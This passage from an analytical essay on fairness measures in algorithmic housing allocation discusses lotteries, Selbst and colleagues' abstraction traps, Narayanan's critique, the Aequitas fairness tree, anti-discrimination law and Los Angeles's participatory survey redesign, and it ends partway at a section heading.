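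| | Allocation rates in A and B | Recall in A and B | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 (no lottery) | 30% and 10% | 51% and 23% | 320 |
| Lottery among the high and middle bands | 24% and 16% | 33% and 26% | 248 |
| Weighted lottery among everyone | 23% and 17% | 29% and 23% | 218 |
| Equal lottery among everyone | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 164 |

All three lotteries narrow the gaps, but mostly by reaching fewer people in need in A. The first reaches 12 more people in need in B than Scheme 1 does and 84 fewer in A. The other two do not help people in need in B at all. Scheme 3 gives people in need the same chance in both groups by using separate cut-offs, and it still reaches 293 people. The argument for a lottery is therefore stronger when it is based on individual claims than on equality between groups.

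A lottery also lets someone with a weaker case beat someone with a clearly stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* raises this objection to drawing lots among everyone above a threshold. In housing, a person with a 50% chance of serious harm could get a flat while a person with an 80% chance does not. Moon and Guha accept that a lottery may be ethically or politically impossible when some people's needs are far more acute than others'.

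These objections are weak when the score does not distinguish between the applicants. Drawing lots within the middle band has no downside in the example. With a real score, a body could limit the lottery to people close enough to the cut-off that their order may be due to chance. The draw would also let the body measure how much a flat helps people in that range.

For some decisions even that is unacceptable. Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, rule out arbitrary experiments with discharge dates. They propose using the natural variation in how full the hospital is. The hospital would discharge patients in order of priority until the number remaining reached a target, so similar patients would leave earlier in busy weeks and later in quiet ones. It could then learn how length of stay affects the risk of readmission.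 In simulations, this reduced prediction errors by 24–25% compared with existing kinds of rules, such as a fixed risk cut-off, and reduced disparities in the cost of readmissions by 38–63%. A housing body might learn something similar by comparing applicants with the same score who applied when flats were plentiful and when they were scarce, provided the periods were otherwise alike.

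## What the measures leave out: the critique by Selbst and colleagues

The measures described so far use records of whom a scheme selected and what happened to them later. Two people who both got flats can look identical in these records, even if one waited a week and the other waited three years and described the same traumas at several offices. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that such omissions come from a mistake about what kind of thing can be fair.

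### Fairness as a property of the whole system

Their argument has four steps:

1. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and set aside everything else, a habit known as abstraction. Most research on fair machine learning does the same and treats fairness as a property of a model.
2. A model is only one part of a larger system, which includes the people who use its scores and the institutions they work for.
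3. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them.
4. To call a model fair apart from its setting is therefore a category error, or what they call "an abstraction error".

Selbst and colleagues belong to the field they criticise. They object to its general method but call most of its individual papers "excellent on their own terms".

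The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is easier to accept in a weak version than in a strong one. A test of a car's brakes can show that the brakes are bad, but not that the car is safe. Similarly, a survey that understates the risk to Black applicants is defective whatever caseworkers do with the scores. But the argument does rule out concluding that a scheme is fair because its model looks fair.

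The critique also applies to some measures more than others. An auditor who compares only the scores of two groups ignores everything that happens after the assessment. When Cheng and colleagues compared enrolment rates in Allegheny County, they measured the combined effect of the model, the county's staff and the housing providers.

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps", each a different way of leaving out the setting.

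### The framing trap: landlords who refuse people

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. In the narrowest frame, an analyst checks only how well a model's predictions match its data. Most research on fair machine learning uses a wider frame, in which the analyst also checks the data for bias. Selbst and colleagues call for a still wider frame that includes the people and institutions that turn predictions into decisions.

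Their example is a tool that tells judges how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if judges follow its risk categories. But judges follow them only some of the time, and if a judge departs from them more often for one group, the guarantee may no longer hold.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes research by Megan Stevenson that found something similar in Kentucky. Risk assessments there benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban counties. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the tool alone would have missed the disparity.

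In housing, landlords can have the same effect as those judges. According to caseworkers, some landlords in Los Angeles refused Black clients. In the invented example, Scheme 3 gives people in need in both groups a 36% chance of being selected. If landlords refuse a quarter of the people selected from B and nobody from A, 27% of B's people in need move in, compared with 36% of A's. An auditor who checks only who was selected would still report equal recall.

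The usual frame also leaves out other influences. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers in Los Angeles. One said that staff have to act when a politician calls about a particular client, whatever the client's score. Another said that Hispanic people make up a smaller share of the people outreach teams reach than of the homeless population. People whom outreach teams never meet may be missing from the data an auditor uses.

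### The portability trap: a survey that spread between cities

The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one setting can mislead or do harm in another. Programmers value reusable code, so the same method may be used to predict loan defaults, reoffending and job performance. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for electricity.

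The VI-SPDAT survey spread in this way. Two consulting groups created it in 2013, and dozens of US communities had adopted it by 2015, according to The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*. Many used it to match people to housing, although its creators have repeatedly said they did not design it for that. One of them, Community Solutions, warned in 2016 that the survey could not replace human judgement. By 2020 the other, OrgCode, had announced that it would phase out support for the survey. Santa Clara County in California and parts of Canada were still using it in 2024.

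The same survey answer can mean different things in different cities. For example, the survey adds a point if someone has taken an ambulance at least four times in six months. People who can't afford an ambulance will get that point less often than others in equal danger, and the number of such people varies by city. A finding that the survey treats two groups evenly in one city is therefore weak evidence that it does so in another.

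Toronto built its own assessment instead. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* reports that the city worked with Indigenous organisations, anti-racism committees, frontline staff and people who had been homeless, and that they avoided the VI-SPDAT because they found such tools can be biased.

### The formalism trap: disagreement about need

The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of concepts such as fairness, which no formula can settle. One difficulty is that mathematics cannot choose between definitions that conflict. Another is that every definition may leave out something essential. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons for thinking so:

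- Fairness can depend on procedure. An employer who fires someone for their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical.
- It depends on context, because only a society's history and customs show which distinctions between people are wrongful.
- It is open to political dispute, so anyone who fixes one definition in code has taken a side.

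Need is just as open to dispute. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked people affected by one county's housing model what they thought of its design. The researchers disguise the county's name, but the model has the same scale, proxy outcomes and fallback survey as the first version of Allegheny County's. The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Each read comic strips about eight stages of the model's design, filled in blank panels with their own ideas, and then saw what the county had done.

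The model predicted emergency-room visits, inpatient mental health stays and jail bookings. A participant who had been homeless thought it favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over people who suffer internally. A service provider accepted that these outcomes might be the best proxies available, but thought they measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people.

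The county's comparison with deaths, described earlier, is a partial answer, because someone's death is a harm to that person whatever it costs a hospital. The comparison does not help someone in despair who never goes to hospital or jail. The director of a Los Angeles housing service worried about a different gap, and told The Markup about a client with terminal cancer. The client clearly needed help at once, but might not have scored highly because they had not been homeless for long.

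Policymakers disagree about fairness as well as need. Johnston and colleagues showed their interviewees one policy with equal allocation rates and another with equal outcomes, and found no consensus. One interviewee distrusted the equal-outcomes policy because its model had learned from past allocations that might have neglected Latino and Asian people. Another questioned equal allocation because not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

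### The ripple effect trap: staff and applicants who adapt

The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Selbst and colleagues point out that a judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A tool can also shift priorities towards whatever it quantifies. A sentencing score that predicts reoffending draws attention to keeping dangerous people in prison, although punishment has other aims, such as rehabilitation.

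Staff in homelessness services have learned how to move their clients up the queue. A Los Angeles housing matcher told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17", the highest score. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* summarises interviews with policymakers and service providers by Karusala and colleagues (2019), which found that workers sometimes reassessed a client when the score did not match their own view of the client's vulnerability. This let them justify a match they already thought right. *Fitting Stories* describes how outreach workers present clients in ways that qualify them for housing.

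Inflating answers may correct some bad scores, but it also changes what a score means. Suppose caseworkers in the invented example inflate the answers of 100 people in A's middle band, which moves them into the high band. The high band now has 500 people for 400 places, so the body draws lots, and about 320 places go to A and 80 to B.

| | Scheme 1 | After the inflated answers |
|---|---|---|
| In need, high band of A and B | 80% and 80% | 72.5% and 80% |
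| Places for A and B | 300 and 100 | 320 and 80 |
| People in need reached in A and B | 240 and 80 | 232 and 64 |

The score is no longer calibrated, and an auditor could easily blame the survey instead of the way staff use it. Fewer people in need get a flat, even in group A, whose caseworkers were trying to help.

The model that Kuo and colleagues studied leaves less room for inflated answers because it uses county records, but as a side effect it gave service providers fewer chances to suggest changes. They had been able to suggest changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year. With the model, they recalled a few information sessions before launch and no follow-up afterwards. One county worker doubted that people could give useful feedback on a model at all, although the comic-strip sessions produced plenty of specific criticism.

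### The solutionism trap: scarcity as a ranking problem

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. Analysts who start from a model and gradually account for more of its setting never ask whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues think starting with technology is especially risky when people disagree about what is fair, or when the situation is too complex to model.

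Some of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea of ranking people for housing. One asked what more the county needed to hear before it accepted that they were "important enough to live somewhere". Others wanted the county to provide more housing, or to help people as soon as they became homeless. Eric Rice, one of the researchers who redesigned the Los Angeles survey, told The Markup that such tools were "a function of a failed system" without enough resources. The news outlet Coda Story accuses city administrators of using the VI-SPDAT to distract from the shortage.

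Better ranking can reach only a limited number of additional people in need. In the invented example, Scheme 1 reaches 320 people in need and a perfect score would reach 400. The body could also reach 400 with its existing score and 160 more flats, since half of the people in the middle band are in need. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on better predictions.

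But even an agency that campaigns for more housing needs a fair way to allocate the homes it has. Los Angeles had about 22,000 permanent units in 2024, most of them occupied, and about 75,000 homeless people. To qualify for some federal housing funds, its homelessness authority also has to use some method of prioritising people.

### What applicants go through

Chantel Jones spent most of four years in a shelter on Los Angeles's Skid Row. A case manager had asked Jones personal questions, including about drug use and contact with the police, and the resulting score was too low for housing. When Jones asked why, the case manager did not know. Staff had official guidance not to volunteer the score or how the survey worked, so that clients would not feel treated as numbers.

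A couple of years later, Jones retook the survey with another case manager. Jones trusted this one more, spoke openly about drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that, a new building opened and Jones moved into a studio flat. A table of selections would show Jones as one Black applicant in need who got a place. It would leave out the extra years in the shelter and the first score, which was low partly because Jones had not trusted the person asking.

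*The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* draws on interviews with 31 staff in Toronto and observations of 21 for about 60 hours. Staff often tell people who phone for a shelter bed that none is free and to call again in a few hours. If callers try again a day later, staff have to repeat some of the questions. Shelters ask again on arrival, partly because privacy rules stop them from seeing what other services have recorded. Only two of the six shelters the researchers visited held these interviews in semi-private rooms. Others used a dining hall or an open area near the entrance.

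The repetition also damages the data. Some clients get angry at questions about race or gender and give inconsistent answers. One worker recalled a white man who said he was Black out of frustration. Staff record what clients tell them, so the same person can appear under different races or genders at different sites. Every disparity measure depends on knowing who belongs to which group, so an unpleasant assessment can distort the figures an auditor would use to check it. But these accounts come from staff, and clients might describe the process differently.

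Waiting is hard partly because people don't know how long it will last. Policymakers in Los Angeles disagreed about whether to tell clients their place in the queue. One feared that people would stop engaging with the government if they knew help might take ten years. Another was uneasy about sharing estimates but admitted they would want one if they were homeless. Some people never reach the front of the queue because staff lose touch with them and take them off the list, as happens in Allegheny County.

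The false positive rate of a fraud check does not measure the harm of being under suspicion. An investigation that clears someone counts as one false positive, whether it took a single phone call or involved home visits and months without payments. Narayanan notes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no chance to appeal. One such system in the Netherlands led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021, and equal false positive rates would not have given the people it accused a way to clear their names.

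### Experiences that a public body could count

A public body could turn several of these experiences into disparity measures.

| Experience | What to compare between groups | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Share of everyone assessed who are housed within three, six and twelve months | Average waits among people already housed leave out those still waiting |
| Dropping out | Share who leave the process at each stage, and why | "Could not contact" may hide people who gave up |
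| Challenging a score | Share who ask for a review, and share of reviews that succeed | People who do not know about the score cannot challenge it |
| Assessment | Minutes, sensitive questions, repeated questions and privacy | A shorter assessment may miss serious needs |
| Investigation | Days of delayed payment, home visits and documents demanded | Equal burdens do more harm to people with no savings |

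Two groups can have equal allocation rates but very unequal waits. Suppose a body assesses 100 people from each group on the same day and houses 20 from each within a year. If those from A wait three months on average and those from B wait nine, the people housed from B spend 120 more months homeless in total than those from A. If the body instead houses only ten people from B, each after three months, the average wait among people housed is the same in both groups, although B has received half as many flats. Counting the waits of everyone assessed, including people who were not housed, would show this difference.

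Successful reviews are harder to interpret. Suppose a survey gives 100 people in each group a score that is too low, and everyone who asks for a review gets a correction. If 50 of these people in A ask but only ten in B do, because fewer of them know they can, the records will show five times as many mistakes in A. In Los Angeles, clients could ask for a new assessment if they thought their score was too low, but this helped only those who had found out they had one.

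Improving one of these measures can make another worse. The county in the study by Kuo and colleagues replaced its questionnaire partly because it was slow and its questions, such as whether applicants had exchanged sex for money, could retraumatise people. Using records instead spared many applicants the interview, which would count as an improvement if the county measured only the length of its assessments. But it also gave applicants fewer chances to explain their circumstances and made the score harder to understand.

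Humiliation, mistrust and feeling judged by a stranger are harder to measure. Researchers could survey people about them, but people who depend on a service may hesitate to criticise it, and those who have stopped using it are difficult to find. It would also be hard to tell from an average whether staff had treated any particular person with respect.

Careful research can sometimes put a number on experiences that seem impossible to compare. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Similarly, a housing body could ask homeless people how much longer they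 would wait to avoid an intrusive interview.

### What Selbst and colleagues propose

Selbst and colleagues recommend considering the traps before building anything, perhaps in the reverse of the order in which they present them. For a housing scheme, this would produce roughly the following questions:

1. Is a score appropriate here, compared with other policies and with the way staff already decide? (solutionism)
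2. Will people change their behaviour in ways that stop the score from working? (ripple effect)
3. Does the scheme leave room for fair procedures, local circumstances and disagreement? (formalism)
4. Do its assumptions hold in this city? (portability)
5. Does the analysis include the people who affect the result, such as landlords and caseworkers? (framing)

An unsatisfactory answer at any stage can be a reason to stop. If the law requires a score, the designers should go on to the other four questions. Selbst and colleagues also suggest running pilots to see how people use a tool, giving the people it affects a formal way to contest its results, and stating openly which value judgements it contains.

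These questions would have helped in several of the cases above, but they do not settle how a body should allocate 400 flats among 2,000 people. Two officials could work through all five with equal care and still disagree about Scheme 1 and Scheme 3. Selbst and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say they are offering a process instead of a solution.

It is also unclear how much of the setting an analyst should include. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they suggest including at least one technical and one social element. An agency could meet that standard by studying its model and its caseworkers while ignoring landlords. They also advise stating which parts of the system an assessment covers, which would at least let outsiders notice the omission.

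Giving up scoring does not remove bias, because decisions still rely on human judgement. Los Angeles policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that some case managers were untrained and that clients who got a good one were simply lucky. Many hoped that a well-designed tool would reduce human bias. In Toronto, which does not rank people by a risk score, the researchers watched six workers carry out six shelter intakes, and each worker did it differently. Narayanan mentions a study in which 10% of judges made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it, which suggests that discretion improves decisions when some people use it, but not when most do.

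Selbst and colleagues agree that human decisions are prone to bias, so they want designers to compare a proposed tool with existing practice, which requires measures. Caseworkers leave fewer consistent records than a model does, so their bias can be harder to detect. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' errors only because it tested their decisions alongside Smart Check.

### Narayanan's case against the fairness frame

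Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further than Selbst and colleagues. He argues that discussions of fairness are too narrow in what they measure and also distract from other injustices by concentrating on differences between groups.

Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not yet committed, or to giving them no effective way to challenge a score. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, so equal error rates would not resolve them.

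Companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score. A tool that scored everyone at random could pass a bias audit and still waste applicants' time and demean them.

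Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage". An employer that cannot identify good workers, or a government that has failed to reduce poverty, adopts an algorithm to cover the problem, and researchers then try to make the algorithm fair. Improving the error rate will not repair harm that comes from a broken institution or a missing right of appeal. Other disputes are political. In 2016, reporters found that white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not a formula, should settle how far a company should make up for past segregation.

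The alternative is to study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", including their goals, staff, appeals and costs. Narayanan wants public bodies to state their goals openly and compare spending on model improvements with other uses of the money. Frontline staff should keep enough discretion to deal with unforeseen cases.

The argument about COMPAS shows that equal error rates are not enough for justice, but it does not show that unequal ones are harmless. A defendant can object both to being detained on the basis of a prediction and to facing a greater risk of wrongful detention than other people. Narayanan accepts that error rates can be a meaningful warning sign, but objects to treating any measure as a constraint that a system must satisfy. The "category error" is therefore to treat a measure as a judgement of the whole system.

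Narayanan also concedes that attention to disparities has had some results. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan says such cases are few and depended on public scrutiny or legal pressure, and that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay deeper reform. In Los Angeles, evidence of racial gaps in the survey led to a new survey and a smaller role for scores, but it did not lead to enough housing.

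The measures are still needed when these choices are left to politics. The argument about Amazon, for example, began when reporters counted who lived in its delivery areas. Narayanan's own account of how officials make decisions supports this reply. It draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they care about only by choosing between particular policies. An official may sincerely favour equal recall until a comparison of Schemes 1 and 3 shows that 27 fewer people in need would get a flat.

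## Choosing measures in a public body

A public body can choose among these measures by working out what is at stake for the people it ranks before it looks at any formulas. Eight questions cover most of what it has to settle:

1. Does selection help people or burden them?
2. Which mistake does the most harm, and to whom?
3. Is the measure of need trustworthy?
4. Which outcomes will the body be able to observe?
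5. What does the law require?
6. Who decides?
7. How large a gap is tolerable?
8. What would stop the scheme?

The body should answer all eight before it sees any test results. Otherwise officials can pick whichever measure their scheme happens to pass.

### Three officials in a housing office

In the invented example, a housing office has 400 flats for 2,000 applicants, of whom 820 are in need. Being selected plainly helps an applicant here, but in other cases the benefit is less clear. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that identified police officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public, so that the department could offer them training or counselling. An officer might welcome or resent that, and the auditors checked for both officers wrongly selected and officers missed.

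The worst mistake in the housing office is to miss someone in need. Three officials could agree on this and still want different schemes.

One wants to miss as few people in need as possible, so she chooses Scheme 1, which fills the flats from the top of the list. It misses 500 people in need, compared with 530 under Scheme 2 and 527 under Scheme 3.

Another thinks everyone in need has an equal claim, whichever group they belong to, and chooses Scheme 3. He has to accept that, compared with Scheme 1, the office misses 1.6 more people in need in group A for each extra one it reaches in group B.

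The last official suspects that the score understates need in B, so she chooses Scheme 2, which gives each group 200 flats. Compared with Scheme 1, it moves flats from A's high band, where 80% of people are in need, to B's middle band, where the recorded figure is 50%. It reaches more people in need than Scheme 1 only if the true figure in B's middle band is above 80%. The office can investigate that before anyone argues about fairness, for example by comparing the scores with a separate measure of harm.

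The fourth question makes the choice harder, because once people have moved in, the office cannot tell which of them would have come to harm without a flat. It therefore cannot calculate recall directly. It can follow the people it turned away and calculate the false omission rate, which is the share of them who were in need. Under Scheme 1 the rate is 33% in A and 30% in B, while under Scheme 3 it is 38% and 28%. The rates are closer together under Scheme 1, so an office that reported only what it could observe would come to favour that scheme without having deliberately chosen it.

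### The Aequitas fairness tree

Saleiro and colleagues tried to turn choices of this kind into a flow chart. Before they released their Aequitas toolkit, they had data scientists and policymakers test it, and both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on linking them to a real problem. The team then designed a "fairness tree" with policymakers. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published on Amsterdam's research site, explains how to use it:

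1. Decide whether fairness concerns who is represented among the people selected or who suffers from errors. For representation, the tree ends at once, with either equal numbers from each group or equal allocation rates.
2. For errors, decide whether to trust the recorded outcomes. If not, the tree ends at counterfactual fairness, which means that a person's result would have been the same had they belonged to another group.
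3. If the outcomes are trustworthy, decide whether selection helps or punishes.
4. If it punishes, decide whom to count. Counting everyone leads to the false positive share, counting the people selected leads to the false discovery rate, and counting the people who did nothing wrong leads to the false positive rate.
5. If it helps, decide whether the body can reach most people in need or only a small fraction. A small fraction leads to recall. For most people, the choice is again whom to count: everyone, the people not selected, or the people in need.

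The housing office could reasonably choose among several of these options. Its 400 flats would cover 49% of the people in need, which is between a small fraction and most of them.

| Where the office ends up | Most equal of the three schemes | Rates in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Scheme 2 | 20% and 20% |
| Recall | Scheme 3 | 36% and 36% |
| People missed, as a share of the whole group | Scheme 1 | 23% and 27% |
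| False omission rate | Scheme 1 | 33% and 30% |
| False negative rate | Scheme 3 | 64% and 64% |

Each official can therefore follow the tree in good faith and arrive at the scheme they already preferred. Even the result for Scheme 1 depends on the end point, because B does worse when the office counts everyone and A does worse when it counts only the people turned away.

### Where decision trees fail

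The tree records why an official chose a measure, which makes the choice easier to challenge. *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng's guide to a pilot version from Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that anyone stuck at a question follow both branches and rank the results. This is sensible advice, but people still need a reason to rank one result above the other.

Some branches also have technical problems that are easy to miss. The tree lists recall and the false negative rate as separate end points, although they always add up to 100%. The choice between them matters only when officials compare groups by ratio. If a scheme reaches 2% of the people in need in one group and 1% in another, the ratio of recall is two, while the ratio of false negative rates (98% and 99%) is almost one. An official who uses the ratio of false negative rates for a very small programme will almost never find a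 disparity.

The false omission rate has the opposite fault. Saleiro and colleagues used it to audit a model that chose 150 people, out of about 400,000 in a US city's criminal justice records, for help to avoid reoffending. The rate was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, which they treated as a bias in the model. But the model left out more than 99.9% of each group, so these rates are almost the same as the groups' base rates. The audit's other figures imply that the data covered about 90,000 Black people. Giving all 150 places to Black people would have lowered their rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the model was equally precise for both groups, its recall was a little higher for Black people, at about 0.7% against 0.6%. Recall is also the measure the tree leads to when places are this scarce.

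If a public body distrusts its records, the tree leads it to counterfactual fairness, the hardest measure to apply. This measure requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person, and *The Fairness Handbook* says that experts rarely agree on one. The hospital programme that used cost as a proxy for illness and the Los Angeles survey both suggest more caution about labels than the handbook, which says that those in most datasets can be trusted. The handbook's formulas also need checking. It correctly describes equalised odds as equal recall and equal false positive rates, but gives the formula for precision.

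A more basic objection is that good intentions can lead a user to the wrong measure. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a similar flow chart, the Fairness Compass, which they say makes the choice "a simple, straightforward procedure". Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies it to a bank that wants to widen access to credit. The bank answers that it has a policy of supporting disadvantaged groups and wants them proportionally represented, which leads to equal allocation rates. Earlier research had shown that this measure can hurt the people it is meant to help, because some receive loans they cannot afford and then default. If the bank had answered that it had no such policy and cared most about false positives, it would have reached equal false positive rates, which avoid the problem. The chart has no step that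 would show the bank that its first answer was a mistake.

Buijsman's own solution draws on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that, once basic liberties and fair opportunities are secure, inequalities are acceptable only if they most benefit the worst off. Buijsman proposes that a body identify the most vulnerable group and choose the measure that affects it most. This gives officials a reason for their choice, but they still have to decide who is worst off. Group A has more people in need, and Scheme 1 protects more of them than the other schemes do. But a person in need in B has only a 23% chance of a flat under Scheme 1, so an official who focuses on those people's chances could use the same principle to defend Scheme 3.

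### What the law requires

British, European and US law all restrict what the office may do, but none of them picks a measure.

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns how a body reaches its decisions, so several fairness measures could help to meet it, but a body that did not check for bias would breach it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

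Section 19 of the same Act covers indirect discrimination. A rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In practice, a gap in allocation rates is therefore a reason to demand a justification. The office could answer that Scheme 1 allocates by need, if it can show that the score measures need well.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, and its preamble mentions housing assistance. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using a system, and to plan what to do if harm occurs.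 The Act leaves the choice of metric to the people who build and use the system.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind. Under the 2024 text, systems made for public authorities that were already on the market have until August 2030 to comply.

US federal policy has moved away from judging rules by their effects. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because it excludes one group more often without good reason. The Department of Justice removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations it funds in December 2025, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its own in January 2026.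 But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Applicants can still sue a housing body on that ground, although the Court said that a statistical gap alone is not enough and warned against numerical quotas.

All three systems make it risky to use group membership in the decision itself. If A and B are racial groups, the separate cut-offs in Schemes 2 and 3 turn some applicants away because of their race. In Britain that is direct discrimination, and a good aim does not excuse it. The exception is a policy that qualifies as positive action, which means a proportionate step to overcome a disadvantage or meet a particular need. In the United States, courts allow a government to classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. An office that wants the results of Scheme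 3 would usually be safer improving the score, its records on B or its outreach, and then applying one cut-off to everyone.

Using group membership to measure a gap is much less risky, and an office that does not record membership cannot check for a gap. The AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions.

### What people choose when asked

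Since the law leaves the measure open, it matters who chooses it, and specialists usually do. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that counted 109 fairness measures and found that nearly half of the studies that try to correct unfairness rely on a single one. When specialists examine several characteristics, such as age and gender, they often apply the same measure to all of them.

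Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide how to assess the fairness of a credit-rating model, a job usually done by specialists. Each participant chose which characteristics to protect, matched them with measures and set the largest gap they would accept, while thinking aloud. They wanted to protect far more characteristics than the law covers, chose different measures for different purposes, and set stricter limits than specialists usually do. Some preferred to design their own measure.

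By contrast, participants in an earlier study of child-maltreatment predictions, which Luo and colleagues describe, chose among three measures and kept the same preference whichever protected characteristic they considered. The range of options may explain part of the difference between the findings. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), which reports on a study of 18 people, argues that existing methods can misinterpret people's values because they do not let people turn their own idea of fairness into a measurable test.

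People's preferences also vary with the stakes. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people tended to prefer equality of opportunity (equal recall) when they saw the risk as higher. This would support using Scheme 3 in housing.

These results are only a rough guide for a housing office. Both credit studies were small, and a lender can approve every applicant who qualifies. The office has only 400 flats, so if it gives one to a different applicant to close a gap, somebody else loses it. People might accept larger gaps once they saw who would lose a place.

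### How Los Angeles redesigned its survey

The CESTTRR project to revise the Los Angeles housing survey, which ran from March 2020 to May 2023, shows how far a public body can share these decisions. The funders and the homelessness authority set its goals, all of which concerned racial equity. The researchers then worked with a community advisory board of 20 people, of whom 73% had been homeless and 59% worked for homelessness services. They also worked with a planning group of about 15 people, which included leaders of public agencies and foundations.

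The people who commissioned the work wanted a tool that treated groups alike, but service providers complained that the old survey worked badly for nearly everyone. In 2020, CESTTRR asked 45 providers at 18 agencies about it. Only 13% thought it worked very well for white clients, and the figures were 6% for Black clients, 5% for Native American clients and 4% for Latino clients. Closing the gap between white and Black clients would therefore not have satisfied the providers.

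The two groups helped choose the adverse events that the new survey would predict. This was probably their most important decision, because those events defined need in every later test of bias. The researchers also revised an early version of the survey that predicted well with few questions, because members thought it was too short and said it left out important subjects.

The advisory board then rewrote questions that were unclear or likely to upset people, voted on the wording and tested it in role-plays. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients at nine agencies, clients were comfortable with the new questions and case managers liked the shorter format.

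The advisers had less influence over how officials would use the scores. CESTTRR left that to local policymakers and warned that some people with low scores may need supportive housing, while some with high scores may manage with less support. The policymakers Johnston and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a fair allocation would be.

An elected or publicly accountable official therefore has to make the final choice and explain it. Consultation can still change that choice, especially if it covers who gets the flats as well as how the questions are worded. Jo and colleagues note that a system at odds with the values of the people involved may lose its funding, which is also a practical reason to take consultation seriously.

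### Setting the tolerance before the test

No real scheme will produce exactly equal rates, so the office needs a limit on how far they can differ. One common limit is the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from US hiring guidelines, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Another common limit allows a difference of up to ten percentage points.

Scheme 3 shows why the office has to choose between them in advance.

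| Scheme 3 | A and B | Ten-point limit | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% and 66% | Fails (14 points) | Passes (ratio 0.82) |
| False positive rate | 7.9% and 10% | Passes (2 points) | Fails (ratio 0.79) |

An official who saw these results before choosing a measure could show the scheme passing by reporting either precision with the 80% rule or false positive rates with the ten-point limit. An opponent could just as easily choose a combination of measure and threshold that the scheme fails.

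The limit also has to allow for random variation. With 470 people in need in A and 350 in B, recall could differ by six or seven points in a given year even if people in need in both groups were equally likely to get a flat, so a limit of three points would often raise a false alarm. *The Fairness Handbook* found no widely accepted way of setting limits and recommends agreeing them with the people involved for each measure and group. The office could do this by working out how many people a gap represents. For example, ten points of recall in B represents 35 people in need.

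### Deciding what would stop the scheme

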